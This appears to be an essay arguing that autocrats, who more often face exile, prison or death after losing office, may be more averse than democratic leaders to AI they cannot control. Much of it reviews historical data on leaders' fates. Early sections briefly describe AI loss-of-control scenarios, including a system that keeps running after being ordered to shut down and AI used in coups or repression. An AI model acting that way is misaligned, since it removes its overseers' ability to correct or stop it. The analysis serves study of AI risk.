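# The Fate of Leaders After Office and Autocrats' Caution About AI They Cannot Control

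## The argument that rulers with more to lose will be more careful

Most elected leaders go home after they leave office, but autocrats, who rule without reasonably fair and competitive elections, more often end up in exile, in prison or dead. Political scientists have recorded these fates country by country, going back to 1875, mostly to explain why leaders start wars or cling to power. The same facts underlie the argument that a ruler whose life depends on staying in power should be slow to hand any of that power to an artificial intelligence (AI) system he cannot control.

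Suppose engineers offer the same powerful AI system to two leaders, a president who may lose the next election and a dictator whose own officers may shoot him if he falls. The system would plan military operations, sift intelligence and run much of the civil service, but the engineers admit that it might escape control. According to the argument, the dictator is more likely to refuse, or at least to want more proof before he switches the system on, because he could lose his life over it, whereas the president could lose her job.

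AI is still tempting to a dictator, perhaps more so than to other leaders. He depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might desert him. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of how small groups could use AI to seize power, raises the prospect that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Many also expect AI to make repression cheaper, faster and more precise, though Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, stress that the technology has inherent weaknesses.

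An elected president, Donald Trump, discussed AI with an autocrat, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Four days before Trump spoke, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

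### Terms

An autocrat, such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq, is the leader of a state whose executive does not come to power through reasonably fair, competitive elections. Datasets define autocracy slightly differently, and identifying the leader can take some work. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza present a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, identifying whoever held power in fact, whatever their title. They count Rafael Trujillo as leader of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942 because he ran the country, although he was not formally president.

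A regular exit is a loss of office under the country's own rules or conventions, as when a president loses an election and hands over to the winner. An irregular exit breaks those rules, usually through force or the threat of it, as in a coup, revolt, assassination or invasion. Goemans and colleagues put direct removal by a foreign state in a separate category, which they define narrowly. They code Salvador Allende's removal in Chile as an ordinary irregular exit because his own country's armed forces overthrew him, whatever covert part another government may have played.

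Post-tenure fate is what happens to a leader personally after losing office. The usual codes are unharmed, exiled, imprisoned and killed. In Archigos, the coding stops one year after the leader loses power, because a punishment that comes soon is easier to link to what the leader did in office. If a leader suffers several punishments, only the most severe counts. House arrest counts as prison, and a fallen president who takes refuge in a foreign embassy counts as an exile.

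The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It uses "loss of control" only for severe scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely such scenarios are. Some consider them implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

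Loss of control would require three things, according to Bengio and colleagues. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A ruler without engineering knowledge can do little about the first two. But the president and the dictator are deciding about deployment, which includes how critical the system's work is, what it can reach (such as the internet or cloud computers), and what it may do without asking.

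The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* is too narrow for a question about rulers, because a system can escape the control of the people responsible for it and do enormous damage even if somebody eventually stops it. A wider definition is more useful, in which loss of control means that an AI system operates outside the control of those responsible for it. An example is a system that manages a ministry's computer network and keeps running after the ministry orders it to shut down. The loss is catastrophic when the harm is very large and people cannot readily regain control.

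It also matters whose control is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper treats control as always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can lose control while another keeps it. For example, a dictator might lose control of a system that his security chief still commands.

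The last term, personal exposure, means how much worse off a leader would personally be if a given event happened than if it did not. A dictator who can otherwise expect to die in bed at ninety is heavily exposed to a coup. But a dictator who expects his officers to kill him next month whatever he does has very little exposure to an AI disaster that would also kill him, because he would fare almost as badly without it.

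### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument goes as follows:

1. Autocrats suffer worse fates than democratic leaders after losing office.
2. Losing control of an AI system would bring such a fate on them.
3. Heavier personal stakes make a leader more cautious, not more willing to gamble.
4. The ruler sees the danger.
5. The ruler's caution governs what the state actually deploys.

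Therefore autocrats would be more averse than democratic leaders to AI they cannot reliably control.

Only the premise about past fates can be checked directly against the historical record, by counting what happened to each leader. About three quarters of the leaders in Archigos escaped punishment in the year after they left power, but only about a fifth of those whom domestic opponents removed irregularly did. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) likewise finds that the manner of losing office significantly affects what happens to the leader next. These figures compare kinds of exit. Comparing autocrats with democrats requires a further count, which can also be made from historical records.

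No leader has yet lost power because an AI system escaped control, so the claim that an AI failure would bring down the ruler is an inference. The AI might displace the government itself, or it might cause a disaster after which generals, party colleagues or crowds in the street remove the ruler who approved the system. Other failures might leave him unharmed. Even if a failure would hurt him, the comparison with the president works only if it would hurt him more than it would hurt her.

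The evidence on whether danger makes leaders careful is mixed. Most of it concerns wars, and part of the literature on leaders' fates suggests that danger can make them take more risks. Political scientists speak of gambling for resurrection when a leader takes a risky course because he already expects ruin, so failure would add little to the loss while success would avert it. A ruler who expects to hang if he accepts a humiliating peace may fight on in a war he will probably lose. When Goemans and colleagues introduced their data, the evidence that leaders resort to conflict when they are in trouble at home was weak. They suggested that earlier studies had gone wrong partly by assuming that losing office is the worst thing that can happen to a leader. A gamble that looks foolish from outside could be rational for a leader who expects prison or death.

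So the same fear could lead the dictator to refuse the AI system or to rush to adopt it, and applying either pattern from war to AI is again an inference. If an AI disaster would not reach the ruler, or if he does not see it coming, his heavier stakes make no difference. But if heavier stakes make leaders gamble, then, contrary to the argument, the dictator would accept risks that the president would turn down.

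Although rulers' statements about AI are on record, their beliefs have to be inferred. Elon Musk has made the argument directly to an autocratic government. After a visit to China in 2023, he said he had warned its senior leaders that a digital superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could usurp the power of the ruling Communist Party, the South China Morning Post reported. Tangermann quotes him in *Wake Up Sheeple* as adding, "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence."

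The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, later described those meetings to CNBC. In *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he said that Musk had got "a very strong reaction" and that some of the officials "really hadn't thought about that". This is a second-hand story from someone who wants governments to worry, and China's foreign ministry was not available to comment on it. If the story is accurate, it partly supports the argument, because the officials found the danger persuasive once they heard about it, and partly weakens it, because some of them had not thought of it before. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that by September 2026 Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks. That is good evidence that some people in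 the government were aware of the danger, but weaker evidence about what the top leader expects to happen to him.

Outsiders can only partly check the last step, from the ruler's caution to the state's behaviour. They can read laws and sometimes learn who approved a system, but they can rarely see whether a general, a provincial governor or a company deployed one without asking. Bengio and colleagues list economic incentives, strategic pressures and the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption among the forces that shape decisions to deploy AI, and these forces also affect people far below the ruler. The president has such subordinates too, but courts and a legislature may stop her from deploying something she wants, so a democratic state could act more carefully than its leader would.

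The conclusion compares the two leaders, assuming other things are equal. It could be true even if both took the system, provided the dictator required better odds. It is therefore narrower than the more common claim that no government will tolerate AI that threatens its power. Tegmark holds that view of both the United States and China. He expects each to impose safety standards to keep its authority, as Web Summit reported in *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people.) He could be right about both governments even if neither is more careful than the other.

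### Uncontrollable AI and safe AI

A ruler who fears that AI might escape control does not necessarily want AI to be safe in other ways. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, such as fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include both unreliability and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market. The argument about rulers concerns only loss of control.

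He might even welcome some of the rest. A system that picked out dissidents from camera footage, never making a mistake or departing from its orders, would easily pass the dictator's test but endanger the people it identified. A strong aversion to losing control may push a ruler towards this kind of obedient AI, and towards spending heavily on research to make it more obedient. That research might benefit everyone if it also kept powerful systems from escaping, but public safety would not be the ruler's motive.

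A government shows caution about losing control of AI when it gives up or delays a useful system because it doubts that it could keep the system under control. Other kinds of AI regulation are little evidence of such caution. An autocratic government that requires chatbots to avoid forbidden political topics wants to control what citizens read, but it might still accept a powerful military system that might not obey. A democratic government's rules against biased hiring software are equally little evidence of its attitude to loss of control.

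### The ruler's stake and the interest of the state

Most published versions of the argument are about countries or governments. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark calls the competition to build AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one succeeds. He concludes that the United States and China should each restrain uncontrollable AI out of national self-interest, just as they set safety standards for medicines and aircraft. This version doesn't depend on leaders fearing for their own lives. It gives presidents and dictators the same reason for restraint, so it doesn't imply that dictators will be more careful.

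The difference has to come from what each leader personally stands to lose, which can be very different from what the country loses. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia. This was a grave matter for the Netherlands, but, as Goemans and colleagues point out, Kok went on to important and very well-paid positions on company boards and in the European Union. A dictator can lose more than his country does. A country recovers from an AI failure that cuts power to the capital for three days, but the dictator may not if his rivals use the confusion to stage a coup. That risk would give him reason to be more careful than the national interest requires.

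A leader's personal stakes can also make him less careful than his country would want. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to war, lists the danger that leaders might choose war because it would benefit them personally. Deploying a risky AI system could appeal to a dictator for the same reason. If the system frees him from depending on his generals, he gains even if the country takes on a danger it would never have chosen.

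A ruling party often has interests distinct from those of the ruler and the state. Musk's warning in Beijing was about the Communist Party losing power, but a party can survive its leader's downfall. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and the Soviet Communist Party governed for more than 25 years afterward. An AI failure that a party could survive by sacrificing its leader would threaten him much more than the colleagues choosing his successor.

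## How much worse autocrats fare after losing office

About 41% of autocrats who lost power between 1919 and 2004 faced exile, prison or death within the following year, compared with about 7% of democratic leaders. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans published these figures in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), using the Archigos data, and the figures are the main evidence that autocrats have more to fear from losing office. Most autocrats still avoided all three outcomes in that year, including Khrushchev, who lived out his last years on a state pension.

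### How Archigos records a leader's fate

For most countries, Goemans and colleagues decide who actually held power by the type of government. They choose the prime minister in parliamentary systems and the president in presidential ones. In mixed systems such as France and Finland, they choose the president, who typically controls foreign policy, and in communist states they generally choose the head of the party. They explain the disputed choices in a file of case descriptions that has grown to almost 900 pages, according to the project's page, *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875 - 2004*.

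Each spell in office is a separate entry, so a leader who rules twice appears twice. Only the worst fate in the first year counts, and prison ranks as worse than exile, so a president who spent a week under house arrest and then ten years abroad would count as imprisoned.

The one-year limit is meant to exclude punishments with other causes. If a court convicts a former leader eight years after he left office, the reason may be something he has done since, or a change of government that had nothing to do with him.

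Leaders who died in office or less than six months after leaving have no post-tenure fate in the data. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain until he died in 1975, therefore counts as neither punished nor unharmed.

### The size of the gap

Debs and Goemans divided the exits between 1919 and 2004 by the type of regime the leader had headed:

| Fate within a year of leaving office | Autocrats (1,059 exits) | Democratic leaders (763 exits) |
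|---|---|---|
| Unharmed | 59% | 93% |
| Exile | 23% | 3% |
| Prison | 12% | 3% |
| Death | 7% | 1% |
| Any punishment | about 41% | about 7% |
| Prison or death | about 18% | about 4% |

The last two rows follow from the others by subtraction. The autocrats' percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. An autocrat was about six times as likely as a democratic leader to suffer some punishment, and about four and a half times as likely to end up in prison or dead. Roughly 430 autocrats suffered punishment, compared with about 50 democratic leaders. The ratio for deaths alone is about seven to one, but it is uncertain because 1% of 763 exits is only about eight leaders, and reclassifying two or three of them would change the ratio considerably.

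In the lower ratio for prison and death, every exile counts as unharmed, but many of them fled because they expected worse at home. Excluding the exiles, because nobody knows what would have happened to them had they stayed, leaves about 23% of the remaining autocrats in prison or dead, compared with about 4% of the remaining democratic leaders. That brings the ratio back to nearly six.

Far fewer democratic leaders than autocrats were punished after losing office (7% compared with 41%), but those who were punished fared about as badly. Prison or death accounted for 4 of the 7 percentage points among democratic leaders and 18 of the 41 among autocrats.

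Escribà-Folch's *Accountable for what?* (2013) gives a higher figure, finding that 47% of dictators between 1946 and 2004 were jailed, exiled or killed as a consequence of losing power. Several differences in counting could account for the six extra points. His period leaves out the years between the world wars, and his list contains only rulers he classes as dictators, though researchers disagree about borderline regimes. He also counts punishments that resulted from losing power, rather than those that came within a year of it. His count covers only dictators, so dividing his 47% by the 7% for democratic leaders would mix two different measures. Together, the two studies suggest that between two-fifths and one-half of autocrats who lost power in the twentieth century were punished with jail, exile or death.

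### Whether exile is a penalty

Exile accounts for more than half of the autocrats' 41%, so that figure depends heavily on whether exile should be grouped with prison and death. Nearly all quantitative studies group them together. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, tested that practice by following 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. They started with 85 exiles in Archigos and changed the list after checking each case. For example, they added Jean-Bertrand Aristide, who fled Haiti after the 1991 coup but whom Archigos does not list as an exile.

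Fifty-three of the 91 leaders (58%) eventually went home. The published percentages imply that about 25 died abroad and about 13 were still abroad when the researchers finished. Assassins killed only two of those who died in exile, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua. The leaders who returned had been away for more than six and a half years on average. Their absences ranged from one day, which Alfredo Ovando Candia of Bolivia spent in the Argentine embassy, to 27 years for Goukouni Oueddei of Chad.

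Of the 53 returning leaders, 58% regained a public position, such as a cabinet post or the leadership of a party, and 19% became head of state again. João Bernardo Vieira, whom rebels had driven out of Guinea-Bissau in 1999, came home in 2005 and won the presidential election within months.

*Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025), a later article about the dataset by the same researchers, states in its abstract that "the majority of exiled leaders eventually return home and resume power". The 2022 figures support the claim about returning home, but they support the claim about power only on a generous reading. About 31 of the 91 exiles (a third) regained a public position, and about 10 (a ninth) became head of state again. The working paper is unclear about whether those 10 are among the 31. Even if they are not, the total is 41, or 45% of all the exiles, and it passes half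 only if the 13 leaders still abroad are also excluded. That total also counts cabinet posts, which carry far less power than ruling the country.

The 91 also include elected leaders, so the 58% is not a rate for autocrats alone. One of those elected leaders, Chatichai Choonhavan, the Thai prime minister whom the army overthrew in 1991, returned from Britain within five months. A dictator who fled a revolution may well find it harder to return, because more than 70% of those who went home had their home government's permission, and a government that overthrew a dictator has good reason to refuse it.

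Conditions abroad varied just as much. Almost half of the exiles still influenced politics at home, and a quarter still led their parties. But prosecutors at home charged a third of them, and about a third had to move from one host country to another, which Kubota and colleagues take as a sign of poor treatment or anxiety. After the Tunisian revolution of 2011, France refused Zine El Abidine Ben Ali asylum, and Saudi Arabia took him in but banned him from political activity. A Tunisian court sentenced him to life in prison in his absence, and he died in Saudi Arabia in 2019.

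A dictator deciding whether to deploy a risky AI system is still in power, so exile would be a penalty for him, even though it is a refuge for a leader who otherwise faces prison or execution. He would lose his office, usually his country for some years, and his ability to protect himself without a foreign government's goodwill. Exile should therefore count toward his personal risk, but much less than death does. The gap between autocrats and democratic leaders is large whether exile is counted as equal to death or left out.

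### What the counts leave out

The one-year limit misses most court convictions. Da Ros and Gehrke (2024), in *Convicting Politicians for Corruption*, recorded every former head of government convicted by a civilian court in their own country between 1946 and 2020. Corruption convictions came an average of 6.5 years after the leader left office, with a median of 5.5 years. According to their supplementary material, the dataset covers 2,146 leaders in 173 countries, all of whom served at least a year.

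Da Ros and Gehrke's data and Archigos capture quite different punishments. In 1989, an improvised military court tried Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, for about an hour, and he was executed immediately afterwards. Da Ros and Gehrke's data exclude such courts, so they do not count his conviction, but he clearly counts as punished under the Archigos rules. If an elected president were sentenced for bribery seven years after leaving office, Da Ros and Gehrke's data would count the conviction, but Archigos would list the president as unharmed. Archigos therefore probably understates the risk to democratic leaders more than the risk to autocrats, whose punishments tend to come quickly.

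Leaving out deaths in office has the opposite effect, making an autocrat's prospects look worse than they are, because many dictators hold on until they die. A ruler of eighty may reasonably expect to do the same. Archigos contains 184 spells in office that ended in a natural death between 1875 and 2004. Even if all 184 had belonged to autocrats after 1919, counting those leaders as unharmed would lower the autocrats' share of punishments only from 41% to about 35%, which is still five times the share for democratic leaders.

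A caretaker also counts as much in these averages as a dictator who ruled for thirty years. Half of the leaders in Archigos lasted less than two years, and one in twenty lasted less than three weeks. A junta member who held the presidency for ten days may have been less hated than a man who ran the secret police for a generation, or he may have had fewer friends to protect him. The overall percentages do not show which of them was at greater risk.

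The figures also don't show that autocracy causes the worse fates. Autocracies are on average poorer than democracies and more prone to coups, and some countries are dangerous for almost anyone who governs them. Goemans and colleagues report that 64% of Haiti's former leaders were punished. Between 1908 and 1915, eight Haitian presidents in a row went into exile, were imprisoned or died violently. A mob dragged one of them out of the French legation and killed him. Haiti's presidents might still have had reason to be afraid if the country had held fair elections in those years.

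Former leaders also often face legal action in Peru, a democracy, though the punishments are far milder. All but one of Peru's presidents who served between 1985 and 2018 were later arrested or charged, according to Axios' *Former leaders have been jailed or charged all over the world* (2022).

The terms on which a dictator leaves also seem to matter, and he can apparently improve his own fate if he has time to negotiate them. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied transitions to democracy from 1875 to 2004 and found that severe punishment was less likely for dictators who left a constitution of their own in place. They used a statistical technique designed to separate cause from correlation, so this is better evidence of a causal effect than a simple comparison of averages.

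A correlation may be enough for a ruler weighing his own prospects, because he cares more about what happens to people in his position than about why. But an average over all autocrats may not describe his position. Goemans found that leaders were punished after about 8% of regular exits and 80% of irregular ones, so a party leader who steps down on schedule has much less to fear than a general who falls to a coup.

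### Recent cases

Most of the data are old. The counts by Debs and Goemans and by Escribà-Folch both stop in 2004. Archigos 4.1, the newest version listed on the project's page, runs to the end of 2015. Smith's *National Political Leaders and Causes of Death* extends the list of leaders to January 2022 and gives a cause of death for those who died within ten years of leaving office. That would help update the count of killings, but not the counts of exiles or prisoners. Anything more recent has to come from news reports.

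Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow in 2024 as rebels closed in on Damascus, ending his family's half-century of rule in Syria. Vladimir Putin gave him protection and refused to extradite him, Africanews reported in October 2025. His exile is reportedly comfortable, with fine dining, luxury shopping and video games, according to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026). Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, resigned and fled to India in August 2024 after weeks of protests. The UN human rights office estimates that the crackdown killed up to 1,400 people. She was still there in October 2025.

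Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar lost power to a military coup that same month. He had led the 2009 coup that overthrew his predecessor, Marc Ravalomanana. Ravalomanana fled to South Africa and was sentenced to life in prison in his absence. He returned after more than five years, was immediately placed under house arrest, and was free the following year. Archigos records only the first of these stages. In November 2025 the army in Guinea-Bissau ousted President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, who fled to Senegal, as the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported.

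Some of these leaders had won elections, and it is debatable whether those elections were fair enough to make them democratic leaders. Democratic leaders sometimes flee too. Gotabaya Rajapaksa, the elected president of Sri Lanka, fled in July 2022 during the country's economic crisis and returned about two months later.

Some of the world's largest democracies have meanwhile prosecuted elected leaders. *Prosecuting the powerful* (Gunitsky, Sinanoglu and Jafarov, 2025) notes that when Nicolas Sarkozy of France went to prison in October 2025, he was the first ex-president of any European Union country to do so. It also says that such prosecutions have become increasingly common in democracies. Since 2024, Brazil and South Korea have also convicted or jailed elected presidents, Jair Bolsonaro and Yoon Suk Yeol. Of the three, only Yoon would count as punished under the Archigos rules, because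 he was in custody within months of losing office in 2025. Bolsonaro had been out of office for more than two years when he was convicted, and Sarkozy for 13 years when he went to prison.

Cases like these cannot show how common such outcomes are, because news outlets write about leaders who flee or go to prison and rarely about those who retire quietly. Lists of prosecuted leaders also miss the autocrats who never leave office. Axios counted at least 78 countries that had jailed or prosecuted former leaders since 2000, and found that monarchies and dictatorships with long-serving rulers were the least likely to be among them. Some leaders may be staying in office because they fear prison.

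### Whether the gap is narrowing

Using the Archigos dataset, Da Ros and Gehrke estimate that a leader's chance of death, prison or exile in the first year out of office fell from more than 30% between 1960 and 1980 to 12% between 2000 and 2015. They do not divide this trend by regime type. Part of the drop must reflect the spread of democracy, since more of the leaders who left office in the later period were democratic.

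The spread of democracy is probably not the whole explanation. If the risks had stayed at 41% for autocrats and 7% for democratic leaders, autocrats' share of departing leaders would have had to fall from about two-thirds to about one-seventh for the overall rate to drop from 30% to 12%. That would be a very large change, so autocrats' own risk has probably fallen as well.

A lower rate of punishment among leaders who leave office does not necessarily mean that leaving has become safe. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, whose work Kubota and colleagues summarise, links a decline in exile since the late 1990s to the growing demand that leaders answer for human rights abuses. If refuge abroad no longer guarantees safety, a ruler responsible for such abuses may fight on when he once would have fled, and those who do leave would be the ones with less to fear.

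The danger from courts has grown over the same period. The share of heads of government with a conviction rose from 2% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2020, and the number convicted of corruption rose from 8 in the 1990s to 31 in the 2010s. Autocrats face this danger too. Gehrke and Yang's *How corruption convictions help leaders gain support* lists Hosni Mubarak of Egypt alongside Sarkozy and Silvio Berlusconi. Even so, researchers writing in The Conversation found that only 23% of countries that became democracies charged their former leaders.

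No systematic count compares autocrats with democratic leaders on both early and late punishments in recent years, but a rough calculation shows how far the gap could have narrowed. If a third of the leaders who left office between 2000 and 2015 were autocrats, which is a guess, and democratic leaders still ran a 7% risk of punishment in the first year, then the overall rate of 12% implies a risk of about 22% for autocrats. That is about three times the democratic rate, compared with six times in the long-run figures. If another 9% of each group were convicted later, the totals would be about 31% and 16%, a ratio of only about two to one. But a conviction is often a much lighter penalty than the ones autocrats suffer in their first year. Unlike a killing, it can also be undone, and successors have pardoned some convicted leaders while higher courts have overturned other verdicts.

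## Who punishes fallen autocrats, and why

An autocrat's fate after losing power depends more on how he loses it than on his being an autocrat. Goemans found that 8% of leaders who left office regularly were punished, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. That gap is wider than the one between autocrats and democratic leaders. Of the leaders who lost office irregularly, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died violently.

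The two gaps overlap, because coups and revolts mostly bring down autocrats. To separate them, it helps to look at dictators alone, as Escribà-Folch (2008), in *Maten al león. El castigo a los dictadores salientes*, did for 388 exits between 1946 and 2000:

| How the dictator lost power | Exits | Stayed home unpunished | Exile | Killed or jailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly handover within the ruling elite | 172 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
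| Seizure of power by members of the elite | 58 | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Military coup | 109 | 26% | 39% | 36% |
| Citizens forced him out | 46 | 33% | 43% | 24% |

The remaining three dictators fell to foreign forces, and none of them stayed home unpunished.

About 16% of dictators who left office in an orderly way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 70% of the rest. The figure for democratic leaders is about 7%, so dictators who leave in an orderly way face roughly twice the risk that democratic leaders do, while dictators overall face about six times the risk. These comparisons are approximate because the periods and coding rules differ, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from how autocrats tend to lose power.

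But a ruler can't necessarily get the 16% odds by announcing his retirement. Rulers who manage an orderly handover probably have loyal colleagues and few enemies strong enough to hurt them, so they might have fared better than average in a coup too.

### The fear of a comeback

Goemans argues that people who seize power in a coup treat the former leader harshly to prevent his return. They usually mean to govern in his place, and he may still have supporters in the army and among the public. They may jail, exile or kill him to stop him from rallying those supporters. After Suharto took power in Indonesia, for example, he kept his predecessor, Sukarno, under house arrest until Sukarno died in 1970. Foreign armies that occupy a country have a similar reason to get rid of its former leader, who could become the centre of resistance to them.

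The new rulers' fear is reasonable. About a ninth of the exiled leaders whom Kubota and colleagues followed became head of state again.

Successors may also want revenge or justice, but Escribà-Folch's findings suggest that justice for past crimes is not their main motive. If it were, one would expect democracies to punish dictators most often, since their courts are freer and victims can speak openly. Escribà-Folch found the reverse. When a democratic government took over, 70% of former dictators stayed in the country unpunished, compared with 56% under civilian dictators and 44% under military ones. Military successors killed or jailed 29% of the dictators they replaced, compared with 16% for democratic successors.

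The pattern is consistent with successors fearing a comeback, but it has other explanations. Democracies often follow a negotiated exit, in which the old ruler obtained promises of safety. Escribà-Folch also points out that military governments are strong enough to punish a former dictator without much risk that he will fight back.

If the old ruler's friends still command troops, punishing him could provoke the comeback his successors fear. Escribà-Folch models this problem as a simple game between a dictator and a united opposition. The dictator decides whether to step down. If he stays, the opposition decides whether to rebel. If he steps down, the opposition can kill him, pardon him or put him on trial. A dictator facing trial can accept it, fight to regain power or try to escape abroad. Each side knows the odds and anticipates what the other will do.

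The game has 16 possible equilibria (combinations of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice), and the dictator keeps power in 12 of them. He steps down and then submits to punishment in only one, which occurs only if a rebellion is very likely to succeed and the old regime is too weak to fight its way back to power.

The game also suggests that good prospects of exile can put a dictator in danger, because an opposition that expects him to escape and return may kill him while it still can. Escribà-Folch found that punishment was more likely when the region had more dictatorships, which might have offered a fallen ruler refuge. This is consistent with the game, but dictatorships also cluster in regions with violent politics, which may be the simpler explanation.

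### Parties, armies and lone rulers

Whether a leader has organised allies who will outlast him depends on the kind of autocracy he runs. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, mainly by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. In a dominant-party regime a ruling party has this control, and in a monarchy a royal family does. In a military regime the officers share it and can restrain the general at the top. In a personalist regime one man has it, even if he is an officer himself. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but Geddes and colleagues class his regime as personalist because he shut most of the military out of decisions.

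According to Archigos data on leaders' fates, 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after leaving office, compared with 37% of dominant-party leaders. The rates for monarchs and military rulers were in between.

Part of the difference comes from what happens to the regime. About half the time, a dictatorship outlives its dictator, and his former allies decide his fate. The party that removed Khrushchev, for example, gave him a pension. If the regime collapses too, his enemies decide. In every type of autocracy except military regimes, punishment was more common when leader and regime fell together. A monarch's risk was nearly half as large if the monarchy survived, but that comparison rests on a handful of cases because few monarchs have lost their thrones while alive. Personalist regimes seldom outlive their founders, so when a personalist leader falls, his enemies usually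 decide his fate.

It also matters which enemies take over. These are the shares of leaders who escaped exile, prison and violent death when their regimes collapsed:

| Type of regime that fell | Replaced by another autocracy | Replaced by a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |
| All types | 27% | 60% |

Leaders were also killed more often when a new autocracy took over (14%) than when a democracy did (6%). A personalist leader whose country became democratic had a 36% chance of escaping harm, the same as a party leader whose regime fell to another autocracy. Countries under personalist leaders were also less likely to become democratic. Force played a part in ending more than 80% of personalist regimes, and fewer than one in five regimes that ended by force gave way to democracy.

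Geddes and colleagues argue that personalist leaders have poor prospects because no institution can protect them after the regime has gone. A well-organised party can survive the loss of power, win seats in the new parliament and perhaps return to government, so its opponents have reason to keep their promises to its former leaders. According to Albertus and Menaldo, Bulgaria's former communists held 44% of the seats in parliament and pressed the government into dropping corruption charges against Andrei Lukanov, one of the last leaders of the old regime.

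A professional army can protect its former rulers by threatening another coup, but the threat is weaker when the army has disgraced itself. Argentina's generals lost the Falklands War in 1982 and gave up power the following year. Reynaldo Bignone, the last to govern, was in prison within a year of leaving office. Even so, the elected government later passed two laws granting members of the armed forces a partial amnesty, which Escribà-Folch presents as a concession meant to ease the transition to democracy.

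After a lone strongman falls, he cannot rely on a strong party or a united officer corps to protect him, often because he weakened the party and the army himself. While he ruled, either one would have been the most likely source of a coup.

Geddes and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and their percentages do not adjust for other differences between countries. Personalist rulers might fare badly partly because they tend to govern poor and violent countries. Albertus and Menaldo adjusted for income, civil war, region and several characteristics of the ruler, and still found that personalist rulers were punished more often than party or military ones. But their sample was small, with fewer than 90 dictators, all of whom left office before a transition to democracy.

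The evidence on military rulers is less settled. Escribà-Folch's 2008 article finds that they are much less likely than personalist rulers to be punished, but Albertus and Menaldo cite his later work as showing that punishment falls disproportionately on both military and personalist rulers.

Party rule and personal rule are also hard to separate. Geddes and colleagues place Egypt under Mubarak and Tunisia under Ben Ali on the party side, but close to the boundary, because both men had taken personal control of much of the decision-making. In 2011 Ben Ali fled Tunisia and the Egyptian authorities arrested Mubarak, so neither man's party saved him from a fate more typical of personalist rulers.

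### Constitutions written by the outgoing regime

A departing dictator can't trust a promise of safety. According to Albertus and Menaldo, the opposition has every reason to offer him immunity while he still commands the army and to withdraw it once he doesn't. Politicians who had no part in the deal may come to power later and feel even less bound by it. One solution is to write the protection into a constitution that will govern the new democracy.

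Chile returned to democracy in 1990 under the constitution that General Augusto Pinochet had imposed a decade earlier. That constitution gave his allies unelected seats in the senate, let the armed forces choose their own head, and tilted the electoral system towards the old elite. South Africa's negotiated 1993 constitution gave the outgoing National Party a share in government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants from replacement.

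Such rules can last even when the majority dislikes them. Changing them takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble, and if someone openly tries to break them, the army and the old elite know exactly when to resist.

To test whether these constitutions protect dictators, Albertus and Menaldo studied the last unelected ruler before each of 113 transitions to democracy. In 54 cases the new democracy began under a constitution inherited from the dictatorship, and 5 of those 54 rulers (9%) suffered exile, prison or death within a year. In the other 59 cases, 14 rulers (24%) did. The published article gives these shares as 4% and 12% because it divides both numbers by all 113 rulers rather than by the size of each group. After adjusting for each country's recent conflicts and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that an inherited constitution lowered the risk by 19 percentage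 points.

Of the 113 rulers, 17% were punished, far below the 40% that Geddes and colleagues found among leaders whose regimes gave way to democracy. The two studies often cover different people. Geddes and colleagues count whoever was in charge when the old regime collapsed, while Albertus and Menaldo count the last ruler before democracy began. Their rulers include 29 caretakers who held power for less than a year to arrange elections. But excluding these caretakers raises the rate only to 21%, so differences in the periods studied and in the definitions of democracy probably matter too.

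Cause and effect are harder to establish, because a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution on his successors may also be strong enough to avoid prison without one. Albertus and Menaldo therefore looked for features of a country that make an inherited constitution more likely but don't otherwise affect the dictator's fate. They chose the strength of the legislature under the dictatorship and the age of the state, since long-established states have the administrative reach to draw up a constitution and make it last. Using only the variation in constitutions that these two features predict, they still found that inherited constitutions reduced punishment.

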